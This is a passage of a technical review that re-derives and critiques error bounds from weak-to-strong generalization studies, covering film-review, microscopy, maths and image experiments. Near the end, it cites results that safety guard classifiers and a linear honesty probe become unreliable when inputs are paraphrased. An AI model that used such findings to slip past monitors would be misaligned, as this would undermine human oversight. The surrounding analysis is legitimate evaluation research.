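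It is also unclear whether correction failed. The 35% error is from the worst of five runs, and it exceeds the teacher's error by about 10 reviews in 500. On average, the students are right on 69.1% of the covered positive reviews, two points more than the teacher, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Some runs improved on the teacher and some did not, and an upper bound of 37% is compatible with both outcomes.

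Two of the published figures for the negative reviews are inconsistent. The average accuracy of 95.5% means an average error of 4.5%, but the largest error is given as 4%, which is below the average. With the reported standard deviation of 1.4 points, at least one of the five students must have had an error of about 5.1% or more, which is as high as the bound. The figures may come from different rounds of training, since Lang and colleagues mention repeating this step several times while they developed their bounds. The discrepancy is too small to undo the students' improvement on the teacher, but it removes the margin between the bound and the error.

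### What happened to the individual labels

The published error rates can be used to calculate how many labels the students corrected. A student's weak error consists of the wrong labels it corrects plus the right labels it spoils, and its true error consists of the wrong labels it keeps plus those same spoiled labels. If the two worst figures for a class come from the same run, there is only one solution, shown here per 200 covered reviews of each class.

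| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weak labels | 22 | 66 |
| Wrong labels that the student corrects | 19 | 27 |
| Wrong labels that it keeps | 3 | 39 |
| Right labels that it spoils | 5 | 31 |
| Mistakes in total | 8 | 70 |

In the positive class the student changes many labels, but it spoils slightly more than it corrects.

These counts also allow a check on the oracle. The students get 19 of 22 mislabelled negative reviews right (86%) and keep 97% of the correct labels, a ratio of 0.89. For positive reviews, the figures are 41% and 77%, a ratio of 0.53. The measured expansions are slightly lower, at 0.85 and 0.50, so the students do slightly worse on the rewritten versions of mislabelled reviews than on the originals. If the inserted keyword or the filter had made the rewritten reviews much easier, the measured expansions would be higher than the ratios, so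 neither seems to have inflated the measurements much.

Given these counts, the measured c is only slightly below the ratio at which Theorem B.1 gives the student's own error rate, so the bounds (5% and 37%) are close to the true errors (4% and 35%). The close match is therefore weak evidence that expansion caused the improvement.

A simpler explanation could also account for the contrast between the classes. The rule labels about 70% of the covered reviews negative, although half of all reviews are positive, so a student trained on those labels will probably lean towards "negative". That alone would make it more accurate on negative reviews, both original and rewritten, and less accurate on positive ones. It would produce high c with correction in one class and low c without correction in the other, even if no correct label spread from a review to its neighbours. Repeating the experiment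 with equal numbers of positive and negative weak labels would help to separate the two explanations.

### Results on the uncovered reviews

For these reviews, Lang and colleagues measured both of the expansions that Theorem B.2 needs.

| | Negative reviews (class 0) | Positive reviews (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes to good points, c₁ | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Non-mistakes to bad points, c₂ | 0.98 | 0.55 |
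| Bound on true error | 37% | 33% |
| True error | 16% | 29% |

Both bounds are below the 50% expected from random guessing, for reviews the students did not train on. Lang and colleagues do not report a threshold q, but the theorem's precondition limits it to 14% in the negative class and 28% in the positive class, so q cannot determine either bound.

The second expansion is essential here. Theorem B.3 uses only c₁, and with the same measurements it gives bounds of 84% and 58%, both worse than guessing. Correctly classified uncovered reviews turned out to have many neighbours with wrong weak labels. This was not obvious beforehand, and it is probably the most interesting result in this part of the experiment.

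However, the bounds rank the classes in the wrong order. The negative reviews have the higher bound but by far the lower error. The low c₁ of 0.16 causes this. The students get around 14% of the uncovered negative reviews wrong, so a ratio of 0.16 means they get only about 2% of the rewritten good ones wrong. This makes sense because someone who calls a film horrible usually gives other signs of dislike, so the review remains easy to classify without that word. Ordinary uncovered reviews are more mixed. The classifier that filters the paraphrases probably widens the difference by removing difficult ones.

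The bound of 37% is also numerically fragile. Putting the rounded figures into the formula gives

(0.12 − 0.98 × 0.11) / (0.16 − 1.14 × 0.11) = 0.0122 / 0.0346 = 35%.

Both the numerator and the denominator are small differences between larger numbers, so the bound is sensitive to rounding. A weak error that rounds to 12% can be anywhere between 11.5% and 12.5%, and over that range the bound varies from 21% to 50%. The rule's accuracy of 89.5% implies a teacher error of 10.5%, and with that value the formula gives 42%. The bound for the positive class is much less sensitive. Its formula gives 34%, close to the published 33%, and changing the weak error by half a point changes the result by less than two points.

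### A student that copies the rule

Lang and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier on the weak labels. The accuracies below are percentages, and those for the SentenceBERT student are averages over the five runs.

| | Rule | Bag of words | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews, trained on true labels | – | 84.9 | 89.4 |
| All reviews, trained on weak labels | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |
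| Covered negative | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Covered positive | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Uncovered negative | abstains | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncovered positive | abstains | 0.0 | 74.9 |

The bag-of-words student exactly matches the rule's accuracy on the covered reviews and labels every uncovered review negative. When the same classifier learns from true labels, it is right on 84.9% of reviews, only 4.5 points behind SentenceBERT, so the words carry plenty of information. With weak labels, it is nearly 32 points behind. How well a student generalizes from a weak teacher therefore depends on how easily it can express the teacher's rule, as well as on how useful its representation is for the task.

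This contrast fits Lang and colleagues' Proposition 4.1, which rules out expansion when a student can copy the teacher exactly. But they report no measured expansion for the bag-of-words student. If the tester ignored robustness, the estimator would give c = 1, because a copy of the rule classifies every good review and every rewritten review correctly. Each rewritten review contains the keyword for its true class. For the negative reviews, Theorem B.1 would then bound this student's error at −13%, which is impossible.

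The theorem avoids this absurdity because it excludes the points where the copy is not robust. A measurement that omits robustness cannot distinguish such a copy from an ideal student. The bag-of-words classifier would have been a good negative control, and reporting c and the non-robust share for both students would have made the test considerably stronger.

### The older condition on the same reviews

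Lang and colleagues also used these data to test the earlier expansion condition from Wei and colleagues, restated on their own scale. This condition works in the opposite direction to the one in Theorem B.1, which starts with good reviews that the student gets right. It starts with bad reviews that the student gets wrong and requires them to have enough neighbours among the good ones. The expansion must exceed α/(1 − α), the ratio of bad to good reviews. Lang and colleagues prove that the original condition already implies this threshold.

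| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Required expansion, α/(1 − α) | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Measured expansion, bad to good | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Condition | holds | fails |

Where the condition holds, the older theorem is about as useful as the newer one. It applies to a student with a weak error of 12% if q is at least 24%. With full robustness, the bound is then 6.3%, compared with 5% from Theorem B.1.

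If a fully robust student repeats the teacher's error on a review, it must also get that review's correctly labelled neighbours wrong. Its expansion can therefore exceed the threshold only if it adds more errors than it repeats. In the counts above, the student adds 5 errors and repeats 3 on the negative reviews, but it adds 31 and repeats 39 on the positive ones, which is why the positive class fails. Adding the corrected labels to both sides shows that the student's weak error must be larger than the teacher's error. It is 12% against 11% for the negative reviews and 29% against 33% for the positive ones. As 29% is the largest weak error of the five runs, all five students fall short in the positive class.

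Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the older condition might hold with another choice of neighbourhood. For these five students, it could hold only if they were not fully robust on the new neighbourhood or if q were large enough to exempt their mistakes. The failure therefore mostly reflects how often the students disagree with the teacher and is weak evidence about the structure of film reviews.

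Theorem B.1 has no such requirement, so it covers students that the older theorem excludes. But in the only case here where this matters, its bound is 37%, which is uninformative.

### How much the design can show

The experiment uses one dataset, one rule, one representation, one kind of neighbourhood and five runs. Lang and colleagues call it limited in scope. Some of these choices also make expansion easier to find or measure than it would be in other settings.

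The teacher's rule makes neighbours unusually easy to construct. Banning two words is enough to move a review out of the covered group, and adding one word moves it back with a different weak label. If the teacher is a neural language model, there is no list of words to ban, so the oracle would have to search for a paraphrase that keeps the true class but changes the teacher's answer. For some inputs it may not find one. Each failure lowers the estimate of c, and the tester cannot tell whether no such neighbour exists or the search missed it.

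The choice of student is also convenient. A linear classifier on fixed embeddings cannot reproduce this rule exactly, as its weak errors show. A network that adjusts all its weights during training could reproduce it much more easily, which would tend to lower c. That case is more relevant to weak-to-strong learning with language models, because the student is usually fine-tuned this way, but the film-review experiment provides no evidence about it.

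Repeating the check with other keywords or embeddings would be cheap, and Lang and colleagues supplied their code with the conference paper.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have replicated the film-review check or measured c for a fine-tuned language model. The closest thing to an extension comes from microscopy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline cell nuclei in images of rat brain. Their teacher was the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, which often fails where nuclei overlap.

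To apply the theory, they cut the images into small patches, each centred on a nucleus, and treated the student as a classifier of patches. An outline of an isolated nucleus counts as correct if its overlap with the true outline is more than 70% of the area the two cover together. They compared the results with hand-drawn outlines for 100 tiles from the training images.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
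| Expansion, c | 0.43 |
| Teacher error | 19% |
| Weak error | 17% |
| Non-robust share | 15% |
| Bound on true error | 32% |
| True error | 16% (17% in the text) |

The student improves on its teacher. Unlike the film-review calculation, this one includes a non-robust share. The bound is about twice the observed error and well above the teacher's 19%, so it is not informative, although Bai and colleagues consider it reasonably close to the observed error. They used the looser Theorem 4.1. The tighter Theorem B.1 gives 25% with the same measurements, and 22% even if the non-robust share is set to zero. Theorem 4.1 may not apply at all, because it requires that the student disagree with the teacher or be non-robust on at most 26% of the patches, and the two published shares add up to 32% if they do not overlap.

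The meaning of c is also unclear for outlines. Two neighbouring film reviews have the same class, so a student either gives them the same label or does not, but two nuclei have different correct outlines. Bai and colleagues describe each patch by seven features, such as contrast, size and overlap with other nuclei, and use these to find neighbours. They do not state how close two patches must be to count as neighbours, or when two different outlines are treated as the same label. Their experiment shows that researchers can apply the calculation in a new field, but it adds little evidence that expansion explains the gain.

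Researchers working on language models have so far used the theory mainly to guide their choice of training data. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned large models on smaller models' answers to mathematics problems. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model taught a 70-billion-parameter one to solve school-level problems. The student reached 75.2% accuracy when trained on all of the teacher's answers. Accuracy rose to 80.3% when Shi and colleagues kept only the problems that the teacher answered consistently. They then had the improved student answer the discarded problems and added its most consistent answers to the training data, which raised accuracy to 81.5%.

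Stricter filtering made the remaining labels more accurate, but it also removed the harder problems, and beyond a certain point the student got worse. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the theory's two effects, since cleaner labels help pseudolabel correction but losing hard problems impairs coverage expansion. This is compatible with a remark in the conference version of Lang and colleagues' paper that uncovered inputs may be more likely to have covered neighbours when the covered group is larger. But the student could also have got worse simply because students need practice on hard problems, whether or not the data expand.

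A direct test on such problems looks feasible. The oracle could keep rewording a problem, without changing its answer, until the weak teacher's response changes from wrong to right. The tester could then compare the student's accuracy on the original and reworded versions. Unlike the film-review experiment, this test would measure expansion for a student whose weights can all be trained and a teacher whose mistakes do not depend on two known words.

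## What the film-review bounds say once robustness is counted

The four error bounds from the film-review experiment leave out the term for the non-robust share, ρ, that appears in Theorems B.1 and B.2. Lang and colleagues explain in an appendix that they ignored this term because they wanted to show that expansion is present. The published bounds (5% and 37% for the covered reviews, 37% and 33% for the uncovered ones) therefore hold only for a student whose answers no paraphrase would change.

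No real student is perfectly robust, so it matters how large a ρ the bounds can tolerate. Lang and colleagues did not calculate this. The figures below put ρ back into their formulas and keep the other published values. Because the measured c is ordinary expansion, the matching ρ is the strict version at η = 0, which counts a review as non-robust if even one neighbour has a different label.

### Covered reviews

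For the negative reviews, the coefficient of ρ in Theorem B.1 is 2c′α/(1 − 2c′α) = 0.190/0.810 = 0.23. The bound becomes 5% + 0.23ρ, which is below the teacher's error of 11% as long as ρ is below about 26%. If ρ were 20%, meaning that one covered review in five had a paraphrase that changed the student's answer, the bound would be 9.7%. For the positive reviews, the bound is 37% + 0.65ρ. This is above the teacher's error of 33% even when ρ is zero, and counting robustness raises it further.

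The negative bound is tolerant of non-robustness because the proof needs robustness only to pass correct labels from good reviews to bad ones, and there are few bad ones. The proof also supports a slightly stronger statement than the theorem. A tester can replace ρ with the share of covered reviews that are good and that the student labels correctly but not robustly. Reviews that the student gets wrong are often close calls and so likely to be non-robust, and this version avoids counting them once as errors and again as non-robust.

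Lang and colleagues suggest that their theory could guide training toward a student that fits the weak labels well while staying as robust as possible. In Theorem B.1's bound, a point of ρ adds 2c′α times as much as a point of weak error, or 0.19 times as much for the negative reviews. If c stayed the same, extra robustness would lower the bound only if weak error rose by less than about one point for every five-point drop in ρ.

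### Uncovered reviews

The coefficients are much larger here. For the positive reviews, the coefficient printed in Theorem B.2 is 1 + α/(c_min/c_max − 2α), or 5.5. One step earlier in the proof, the same coefficient is

1 + c₂α / (c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α),

which is only 1.6. Lang and colleagues replaced this expression with a simpler and looser one. With the sharper version the bound is 33% + 1.6ρ_T, where ρ_T is the non-robust share among the uncovered reviews. It is better than random guessing if ρ_T is below about 11%. With the printed coefficient, the limit would be 3%.

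The simplification fails for the negative reviews. The ratio c_min/c_max is 0.16/0.98 = 0.16, which is less than 2α = 0.22, so the denominator is negative and the coefficient is about −0.9. The bound would then fall as the student became less robust, which is absurd. The sharper expression still works because its denominator is small but positive, and it gives a bound of 37% + 4.1ρ_T.

The precondition of Theorem B.2 is stricter still, requiring w + ρ_T < c₁(1 − q − α). Even with q = 0, the right-hand side is only 0.142. The weak error w is 0.12, so ρ_T must be below 2.2%. At that limit the bound is 46%. A tester can skip the precondition by directly ruling out that the student is wrong on nearly every uncovered review, but this gains little because the bound reaches 50% when ρ_T is about 3%.

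| Reviews | Bound with robustness | Baseline | Informative if the non-robust share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered negative | 5% + 0.23ρ | 11% | 26% |
| Covered positive | 37% + 0.65ρ | 33% | never informative |
| Uncovered negative | 37% + 4.1ρ_T | 50% | 2.2% (from the precondition) |
| Uncovered positive | 33% + 1.6ρ_T | 50% | 11% |

The uncovered negative bound is also sensitive to small changes in c₁. With ρ_T still at zero, lowering c₁ from 0.16 to 0.14 raises the bound from 35% to 73% (0.0122/0.0168). That change in c₁ amounts to two or three reviews. The students get about 20 of the roughly 890 rewritten good reviews wrong, and c₁ would be 0.14 if they got 18 wrong. Sampling noise alone could easily change the count by four or five.

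Theorem B.3 has no such small denominator, and its coefficient of ρ_T is 1. But even without the robustness term, its bounds (84% and 58%) are worse than guessing, so it is uninformative however robust the student is.

### Estimating the non-robust share

To estimate robustness, a tester can draw fresh reviews from one group, paraphrase each, discard any paraphrase that changes the true class, and count how often the trained student's label changes. The fraction of review-paraphrase pairs where the label changes estimates γ, the chance that a random neighbour of a random review gets a different label. One paraphrase per review is enough, given enough reviews. Markov's inequality then gives ρ ≤ γ/η.

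At η = 10%, for example, the covered negative bound would be informative if γ were below 2.6%. The limit for the uncovered positive reviews would be 1.1%, and for the uncovered negative ones 0.2%. (These figures assume that c keeps its published value, which is doubtful for any η above 0.)

Markov's inequality allows for the worst case, so its bound is often loose. If exactly 2% of every review's neighbours had a different label, ρ at η = 10% would be zero, but the inequality would only bound it at 20%. A tester could avoid much of this looseness by drawing perhaps 50 paraphrases of each review and estimating the share with a different label for each review separately.

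At η = 0, the estimate depends on how many paraphrases the tester tries. In the same example, all the reviews are non-robust, but the tester would detect only about 10% of them with five random paraphrases, 64% with 50, and 98% with 200. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models. The share of benchmark questions that the models answered consistently fell steadily as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five, and adding the paraphrases in reverse order gave nearly the same curve.

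Lang and colleagues define a neighbour as anything the paraphrase model could produce, which makes the strict version harder still. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a literal reading would make nearly every review a neighbour of every other and bring the strict ρ close to 100%. A usable definition needs a cut-off, such as a minimum probability or a similarity threshold.

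The distribution of the paraphrases also matters for estimating γ, though not for estimating c, because γ is an average over neighbours as they occur in the data. A paraphrase model may favour smooth, conventional wording. If the student handles such wording better than the way people actually write, the test will overstate its robustness.

### Why a tolerance for label changes requires robust expansion

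The strict ρ is so demanding that allowing η above 0 is a natural choice. Lang and colleagues present this as an advance over earlier theories because it covers students that have a few misleading neighbours around every input. But c must then be robust expansion, which they did not measure.

Suppose every good review has 100 equally likely neighbours, 95 good and 5 bad, and every bad review is a neighbour of some good one. A student that copies the teacher gets all the good reviews right and all the bad ones wrong. At η = 5%, it counts as robust at every good review, since only 5 of the 100 neighbours get a different label. Ordinary expansion is 1, because the neighbours of the good reviews include all the bad ones. Putting c = 1 and the ρ for η = 5% into Theorem B.1 would give a negative bound on this student's error.

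Robust expansion prevents this mistake by leaving out up to a fraction η of the link weight. Here the links to bad reviews carry exactly 5% of the weight, so all of them can be left out and the expansion is zero.

The film reviews may have the same problem. About 110 (0.9%) of the 12,500 negative reviews in the test half are bad points. If these bad points receive a similar share of the link weight from the good reviews, robust expansion is zero for any η of 0.9% or more. The real share could well be smaller, because few paraphrases of a review would replace "horrible" with "incredible". With η below 0.9%, Markov's inequality would require the student to change its label for fewer than about one paraphrase in 400.

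The tester can avoid this problem by linking good reviews only to bad ones and ignoring all other paraphrases, because Theorem B.1 holds for any symmetric neighbourhood. The fraction η then refers only to these links and can be larger. However, the tester must measure robustness on the same links, which are paraphrases that swap one keyword for the other. A student that learned from those two words is probably least robust to that change.

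Lang and colleagues generated pairs of this kind to measure expansion. They did not report how often the student's label changed within a pair, but their other figures bound it. The students get 86% of the mislabelled negative reviews right, according to the counts in the previous section. The measured c of 0.85 implies that they get about 82% of the rewritten versions right. The two labels therefore differ in between 4% and 31% of the pairs.

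For correctly labelled negative reviews, the expansion measured in the opposite direction gives a range of 0.5% to 5%. If all these figures describe the same training run, weighting the two groups by size gives a γ between 1% and 8%. At η = 25%, ρ would then be at most 4% in the best case and 32% in the worst, compared with a limit of 26%. So the covered negative bound could remain informative, provided robust expansion at η = 25% is still close to 0.85.

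Testing that last condition would take considerably more work than the original check. Robust expansion depends on the smallest group of bad reviews that the remaining links can reach. Finding that group means first discarding the bad reviews with the least probability of good reviews around them. The tester would have to estimate that probability, at least in relative terms, for every bad review, and a single paraphrase from the oracle provides no information about it.

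### How often models change their answers under paraphrase

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of ρ for the film-review students. Recent results on other tasks give a rough idea of what to expect, but they vary widely.

The closest comparison is with guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports how often paraphrasing changed the classifications of six such models, grouped by the models' original confidence.

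| Original verdict | Share of labels that changed |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Ambiguous (score between 0.25 and 0.75) | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe | 36% to 75% |

Some of the percentages in the last two rows equal simple fractions such as 5/6 and 10/13, so they may come from very small groups, but the contrast with the first row is still large. Even when the average rate of change is low, the classifier can be unreliable on a particular group of inputs.

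If reviews behaved like the safe and ambiguous inputs, the tolerable ρ would allow at most 2% to 9% of the uncovered negative reviews to be ambiguous, depending on which guard model the student resembled. A share that low seems unlikely for a student that gets around 14% of these reviews wrong. The limit would be between 13% and 46% for the uncovered positive reviews and at least 31% for the covered negative ones. But if the student's confident labels changed as often as the confidently unsafe verdicts, none of the bounds would be informative.

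*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 language models on four benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics. Paraphrasing the questions usually had only a modest effect on overall accuracy, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates above 23% in the worst cases. A ρ of 23% would raise the covered negative bound to 10.4%, just below the teacher's error, and the uncovered positive bound to about 69%. The 23% figure may not apply to film reviews, because answering questions with many possible answers is a different task from sorting reviews into two classes.

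These results also show why similar accuracy on original and rewritten reviews is weak evidence of robustness. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the average, but each counts towards ρ.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests the same kind of model as the film-review student, a linear classifier on a network's internal representation. The classifier separated honest from dishonest behaviour almost perfectly on questions with their original wording, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of at least 0.9997. On paraphrased questions the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. This happened in all five models tested and with three kinds of paraphrase, including simple word substitution.

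That is a reason not to assume that a linear student is robust just because it is simple. It does not give a value for ρ, because AUC measures ranking, not label changes. SentenceBERT should also do better than this, since its training pulls the representations of related texts together.

On this evidence, the covered negative bound has a reasonable chance of holding at a realistic ρ. The uncovered positive bound could hold or fail, and the uncovered negative bound probably fails.

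### Why the bounds fit so closely

With ρ left out, the published bounds for the covered reviews are within about two points of the true errors. This is less impressive than it looks, because it follows almost entirely from the arithmetic that made the bound exact for a single student earlier. That arithmetic does not depend on robustness or expansion.

Let g be the student's accuracy on the good reviews, b its accuracy on the bad ones, and e its true error on both together. The weak error w and the true error e both include the good reviews that the student gets wrong. They differ only in the bad reviews, where w includes the ones it gets right and e the ones it gets wrong, so

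e = w + α − 2αb.

If the measured expansion is c = b/g, then c′ = b/(1 − e), which means that b = c′(1 − e). Substituting this and solving for e gives

e = (w − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α),

which is exactly the bound in Theorem B.1 with ρ = 0. When c is the ratio of the two accuracies, the bound equals the true error whatever the student is like.

The film-review check differs from this only in taking b from the rewritten versions of the bad reviews instead of the originals. For the negative reviews, accuracy is 86% on the originals and about 82% on the rewritten versions, which turns an error of 4% into a bound of 5%. For the positive reviews, the accuracies are 41% and 38%, which turns an error of 35% into a bound of 37%. The gap between bound and error therefore measures how much worse the student does on the rewritten reviews.

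If the students had done better on the rewritten reviews than on the originals, the calculated bound would have been lower than the true error. Apart from sampling noise, this would have shown that ρ could not be zero. The bag-of-words student is an example, with a calculated bound of −13% and a true error of 10.5%. If c stayed at 1, ρ would have to be at least 89.5% to raise the bound to the true error. A ρ that high is plausible for a copy of the rule, because swapping the keyword always changes its answer, but the precondition of Theorem B.1 then excludes the copy.

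### True labels and the purpose of the check

These bounds are a roundabout way to certify a model. To find c for the covered negative reviews, the tester needs true labels for about 1,000 reviews and a way to make sure that the paraphrases keep their class. Lang and colleagues used a classifier trained on true labels for that. With the same 1,000 labels, the tester can measure the student's error directly, at 4% with a 95% margin of a little over one point. This requires no paraphrases or assumptions about robustness.

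The check can be defended as a test of an explanation. Lang's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Weak Supervision* (2025), presents the theory as an account of when and why weak labels can train a strong model. An explanation can be valuable even if its formula is a poor way to calculate the error, so it is worth testing even on data where the error can be measured directly.

This defence is reasonable, but it changes what counts as a success. The equation e = w + α − 2αb implies that the student improves on its teacher exactly when b is greater than w/(2α), so high accuracy on the bad reviews is just another description of the improvement. The theory explains this accuracy by claiming that bad reviews have good neighbours and that the student treats neighbours alike. A test of the explanation has to examine the second claim separately.

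The pairs from the film-review experiment would allow such a test. The student is 86% accurate on one version of the mislabelled negative reviews and 82% accurate on the other. If its answers to a review and its rewritten version were statistically independent, they would differ in about 26% of pairs. The published figures are consistent with any rate from 4% to 31%. A rate near 4% would show that the student treats the two versions alike far more often than its accuracy would produce. If the rate were near 26%, that would suggest that the links between reviews contribute little to the student's success, and would favour the simpler explanation that it leans towards "negative". Measuring the rate would require only the student's answers to pairs that Lang and colleagues have already generated.

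## Image experiments with generated and augmented pictures

Researchers looked for expansion in images before anyone tried to measure it in text. Wei and colleagues searched an image generator's output for correctly labelled pictures that lie close to wrongly labelled ones. A later group tested how easily a classifier can distinguish altered pictures of different kinds. Neither experiment estimates the c in Theorems B.1 and B.2, although the first comes fairly close.

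### Neighbours from an image generator

Wei and colleagues give each image a set of permitted variants, which contains everything within a small distance r of the image or of an augmented copy, such as a crop. Two images are neighbours if their sets overlap. Without augmentation, neighbours are at most 2r apart. Their c measures the size of a set's neighbourhood relative to the size of the set. A set is part of its own neighbourhood, so c is never below 1, whereas the scale of Lang and colleagues starts at 0.

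An image generator can supply the whole population of pictures that a test of expansion needs. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a picture, so a small change to the vector gives a slightly different picture from the same population. Wei and colleagues used BigGAN, which produces pictures of a requested kind of object.

1. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of ten broad classes, such as dogs, trucks and fungi, and trained a classifier on them. It was right on 93.74% of validation pictures, so its mistakes fill about 6.26% of the population.
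2. They took 200 pictures per class and adjusted the vector behind each one in 2,000 small steps, looking for a picture that stayed close to the original but that the classifier got wrong.
3. They measured the distance from each original to the mistake that the search had found. For 20% of the originals, it was at most 19.765.

The classifier is the teacher. When 2r is 19.765, its mistakes make up 6.26% of the population and their neighbourhood covers at least 20%, a ratio of 3.2. The true neighbourhood could be larger, because the search can miss neighbours, just as a language model can miss a suitable paraphrase. In a sample of 100,000 generated pictures, the nearest ones were much further away. The experiment therefore shows that a population can contain links that even a large sample lacks.

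The ratio partly reflects the choice of radius, which Wei and colleagues appear to have set after seeing the distances, at the point where a fifth of the originals had a neighbour. A slightly smaller radius would have put the ratio below the 3 that their theorem requires, and a larger one would have raised it.

They equate the distance of 19.765 with an average change of 0.024 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But 0.024 is the squared distance divided by the number of pixels, so it is probably a mean square. The root-mean-square change in a colour value would then be about 0.09, or 23 of 255 brightness steps. They say the paired pictures still look very similar.

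The 20% also includes pictures that the classifier had already got wrong. Without them, the correctly labelled neighbours make up about 13.7% of the population. On Lang and colleagues' scale, expansion from bad points to good points is then 0.137/0.937 = 0.15, which meets the older condition's requirement of more than 0.067. That condition held for negative film reviews but failed for positive ones.

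However, Wei and colleagues tested only one set, but their definition covers every set up to a certain size. They tested the set of all the teacher's mistakes, which are the mistakes a student would make if it copied the teacher exactly. A student that corrects some of these mistakes has a smaller mistake set, which may expand less. If half of the mistakes accounted for all the correctly labelled neighbours, the ratio for the whole set would still be 3.2, but the other half would have no such neighbours. The estimate also pools the ten classes, while the theorem requires expansion in each one.

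Theorem B.1 requires expansion in the opposite direction, from good points that the student gets right to bad points. To measure this, a tester would have to start from mislabelled pictures and count how many have a correctly labelled neighbour that the student gets right. This search started from random pictures, so it cannot measure that expansion.

Generated images may also expand more readily than real photographs do. Wei and colleagues prove that a class expands by a factor of 1.5, for sets up to half its size, if its images are produced from Gaussian random numbers by a function that doesn't stretch or shrink distances too much. BigGAN is broadly this kind of function, though it may not meet the exact condition. Real photographs could have gaps between them that a smooth generator fills in.

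*Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the experiment as a way to verify the expansion assumption. Wei and colleagues conclude only that it supports the assumption, which is fairer because the experiment tested one set at one radius.

### Whether the neighbours helped the student

Wei and colleagues then trained a student on the first classifier's labels for 100,000 more generated pictures, penalizing it when small pixel changes altered its answer. The student's accuracy was 95.69%, two points above the first classifier's. They also tested the student on the misclassified pictures from the earlier search, leaving out those within a distance of 1 of their original because the original was probably misclassified already. The student got 67.27% of them right and did better on those closer to their originals.

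The theory predicts this pattern, but there is a more mundane explanation. The search produced these mistakes by making small changes to an ordinary picture that pushed the teacher towards a wrong answer. Many of them probably lie close to the teacher's decision boundary, so almost any retrained classifier with a slightly different boundary would get some of them right. Training a second student on the same labels without the consistency penalty would have shown how much of the improvement depends on treating neighbouring pictures alike.

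Wei and colleagues did not put their estimate into an error bound. The following calculation does so, on the generous assumption that the ratio of 3.2 holds for every set and every class. If the student disagrees with the teacher as often as the teacher is wrong, their bound becomes

true error ≤ 5.7% + 2.9 × (share of pictures at which the student is inconsistent).

The teacher's error is 6.3%, so the bound is informative only if the student is inconsistent on fewer than about 0.2% of pictures. That is hard to believe, because consistency here means that no change of length up to 9.9 alters the student's answer, and the student still got a third of the nearby mistakes wrong. In the other experiments, the penalty covered only changes of length 1. The student's actual error is 4.3%, so it improved on its teacher, but the bound probably cannot explain the improvement.

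There is better evidence that consistency itself matters. Wei and colleagues took six pairs of image datasets, such as two collections of handwritten digits in different styles, and trained a teacher on one dataset in each pair. They trained students on the teacher's labels for the other dataset, with and without the penalty. The penalty raised accuracy on all six pairs, by 0.3 to 19.1 points. These are single runs and do not measure expansion, but they suggest that students improve partly because they treat neighbours alike.

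### Links through augmentation

Augmentation can also link images. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) defines an augmentation graph, whose points are all the augmented versions of all images in a population. The weight of the link between two points is the probability that a random image, augmented twice, produces both of them. For example, two differently tinted crops of the same bird picture are linked, while most other pairs are not. As with paraphrases, a sample contains hardly any of these links. Average link weight also doesn't measure expansion, because links with very little weight can still reach every member of another group.

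In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) estimated average links of this kind for domain adaptation, where a model has labels for images in one domain, such as sketches, and must classify images in another, such as photographs. They first trained the network on unlabelled images from both domains by contrastive learning, which gives similar representations to two augmented versions of the same image and pushes the representations of random pairs apart. They then trained the network to classify using only the labelled images.

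They prove that this works, in a simplified model of the graph, if groups that differ in only one respect have stronger links than groups that differ in both. Clock sketches, for example, need stronger links to clock photographs and to butterfly sketches than to butterfly photographs. (Links within a group must be the strongest of all.)

A toy case with one image per group shows why. The network can learn only three of four candidate features: a constant, the class, the domain, and a mixed feature that puts clock sketches together with butterfly photographs. It drops the feature that the links support least. If the condition holds, it drops the mixed feature, and a boundary between clocks and butterflies learned on sketches also works on photographs. If the links between sketches and photographs of the same class are the weakest, it drops the class feature instead. A classifier trained on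 sketches then relies on the mixed feature and gets every photograph wrong.

### Estimating the links with classifiers

Shen and colleagues estimated the connectivity between two groups by training a classifier to distinguish their augmented images and measuring its error on test images. If both groups often produce the same augmented image, no classifier can reliably identify which group it came from. For groups of equal size, an ideal classifier's error would range from 0% with no overlap to 50% with complete overlap.

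They did this on two datasets. Living-17 has 17 classes of animals, and its two domains contain different subtypes, such as different species of ape. Their version of DomainNet has 40 classes of objects in four domains: photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. The table gives average errors as percentages. CLIP is a large image model that others had already trained on captioned pictures.

| Dataset and classifier | Different class, same domain | Same class, different domain | Both different |
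|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, trained from scratch | 21.4 | 36.6 | 19.6 |
| DomainNet, trained from scratch | 32.9 | 27.4 | 25.1 |
| DomainNet, fine-tuned CLIP | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The last column has the smallest number in each row, as the theory requires, but for photographs and paintings this holds only after averaging over the two domains. A classifier trained from scratch has an error of 24.5% when separating two classes of photographs, but 28.1% when separating photographs from paintings of a different class. This may not matter much, since a 2022 follow-up by HaoChen and others dropped the requirement on links between classes.

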